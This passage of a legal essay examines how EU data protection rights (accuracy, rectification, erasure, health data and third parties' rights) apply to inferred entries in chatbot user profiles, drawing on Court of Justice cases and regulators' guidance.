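It is harder to say whether the entry is inaccurate. The Court also held in *Nowak* that accuracy depends on the purpose of the data. A candidate can't have wrong exam answers corrected afterwards, because they accurately show what he knew at the time. By the same reasoning, a transcript in which the user says she feels sick about her bank balance is accurate, even if she was exaggerating. But the purpose of the profile entry is to guide answers today, so it is out of date if she is no longer worried.

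European regulators' guidelines on profiling, revised in 2018, apply the rights of rectification and erasure to the conclusions in a profile as well as the data behind it. In one example, a medical system places a person in a group with a high risk of heart disease. The classification isn't necessarily wrong if the person never becomes ill, because it only describes a probability, but they may be able to add a statement of their own. A chatbot company could make the same argument about a profile entry that reads "may be anxious about money". The argument would be much less convincing for "is anxious about money", which presents a guess as a fact, so labelling inferences helps the company legally as well as helping the user.

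No judgment has yet settled what evidence a user must provide to correct a chatbot profile. In the *Deldits* case of 2025, which concerned a person's gender in a Hungarian register, the Court accepted that someone who asks for a correction may have to provide relevant and sufficient evidence, as far as can reasonably be expected. It's hard to think of better evidence of a feeling than the person's own word, so a company that kept the entry because its model still classified her as anxious would probably be in a weak position.

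It's also unclear when a worry counts as health data. "Has an anxiety disorder" clearly does, while an ordinary worry about rent probably doesn't. But in 2022 the Court held that information which indirectly reveals a sensitive fact can fall under the stricter rules. An entry about money worries might fall under them too if other entries mention panic attacks and a prescription.

The European Data Protection Board's opinion of December 2024 mainly concerns personal data used to develop AI models, and the French regulator's recommendations of February 2025 deal largely with people's rights over training data and the resulting models. Neither settles whether clicking "delete" on a chat is also a request to erase the notes derived from it. A user who asks a company to erase everything about her divorce is clearly asking it to erase those notes too, but a user who deletes a single chat may only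 want a shorter chat list. A product could avoid the uncertainty by showing her the notes and asking whether to delete them as well.

The law also protects people who don't use the chatbot. An entry like "Married to Daniel" in a user's profile is also information about Daniel, who has much the same rights as the user to correct or erase it. But he has no settings page, and he probably doesn't know the entry exists.
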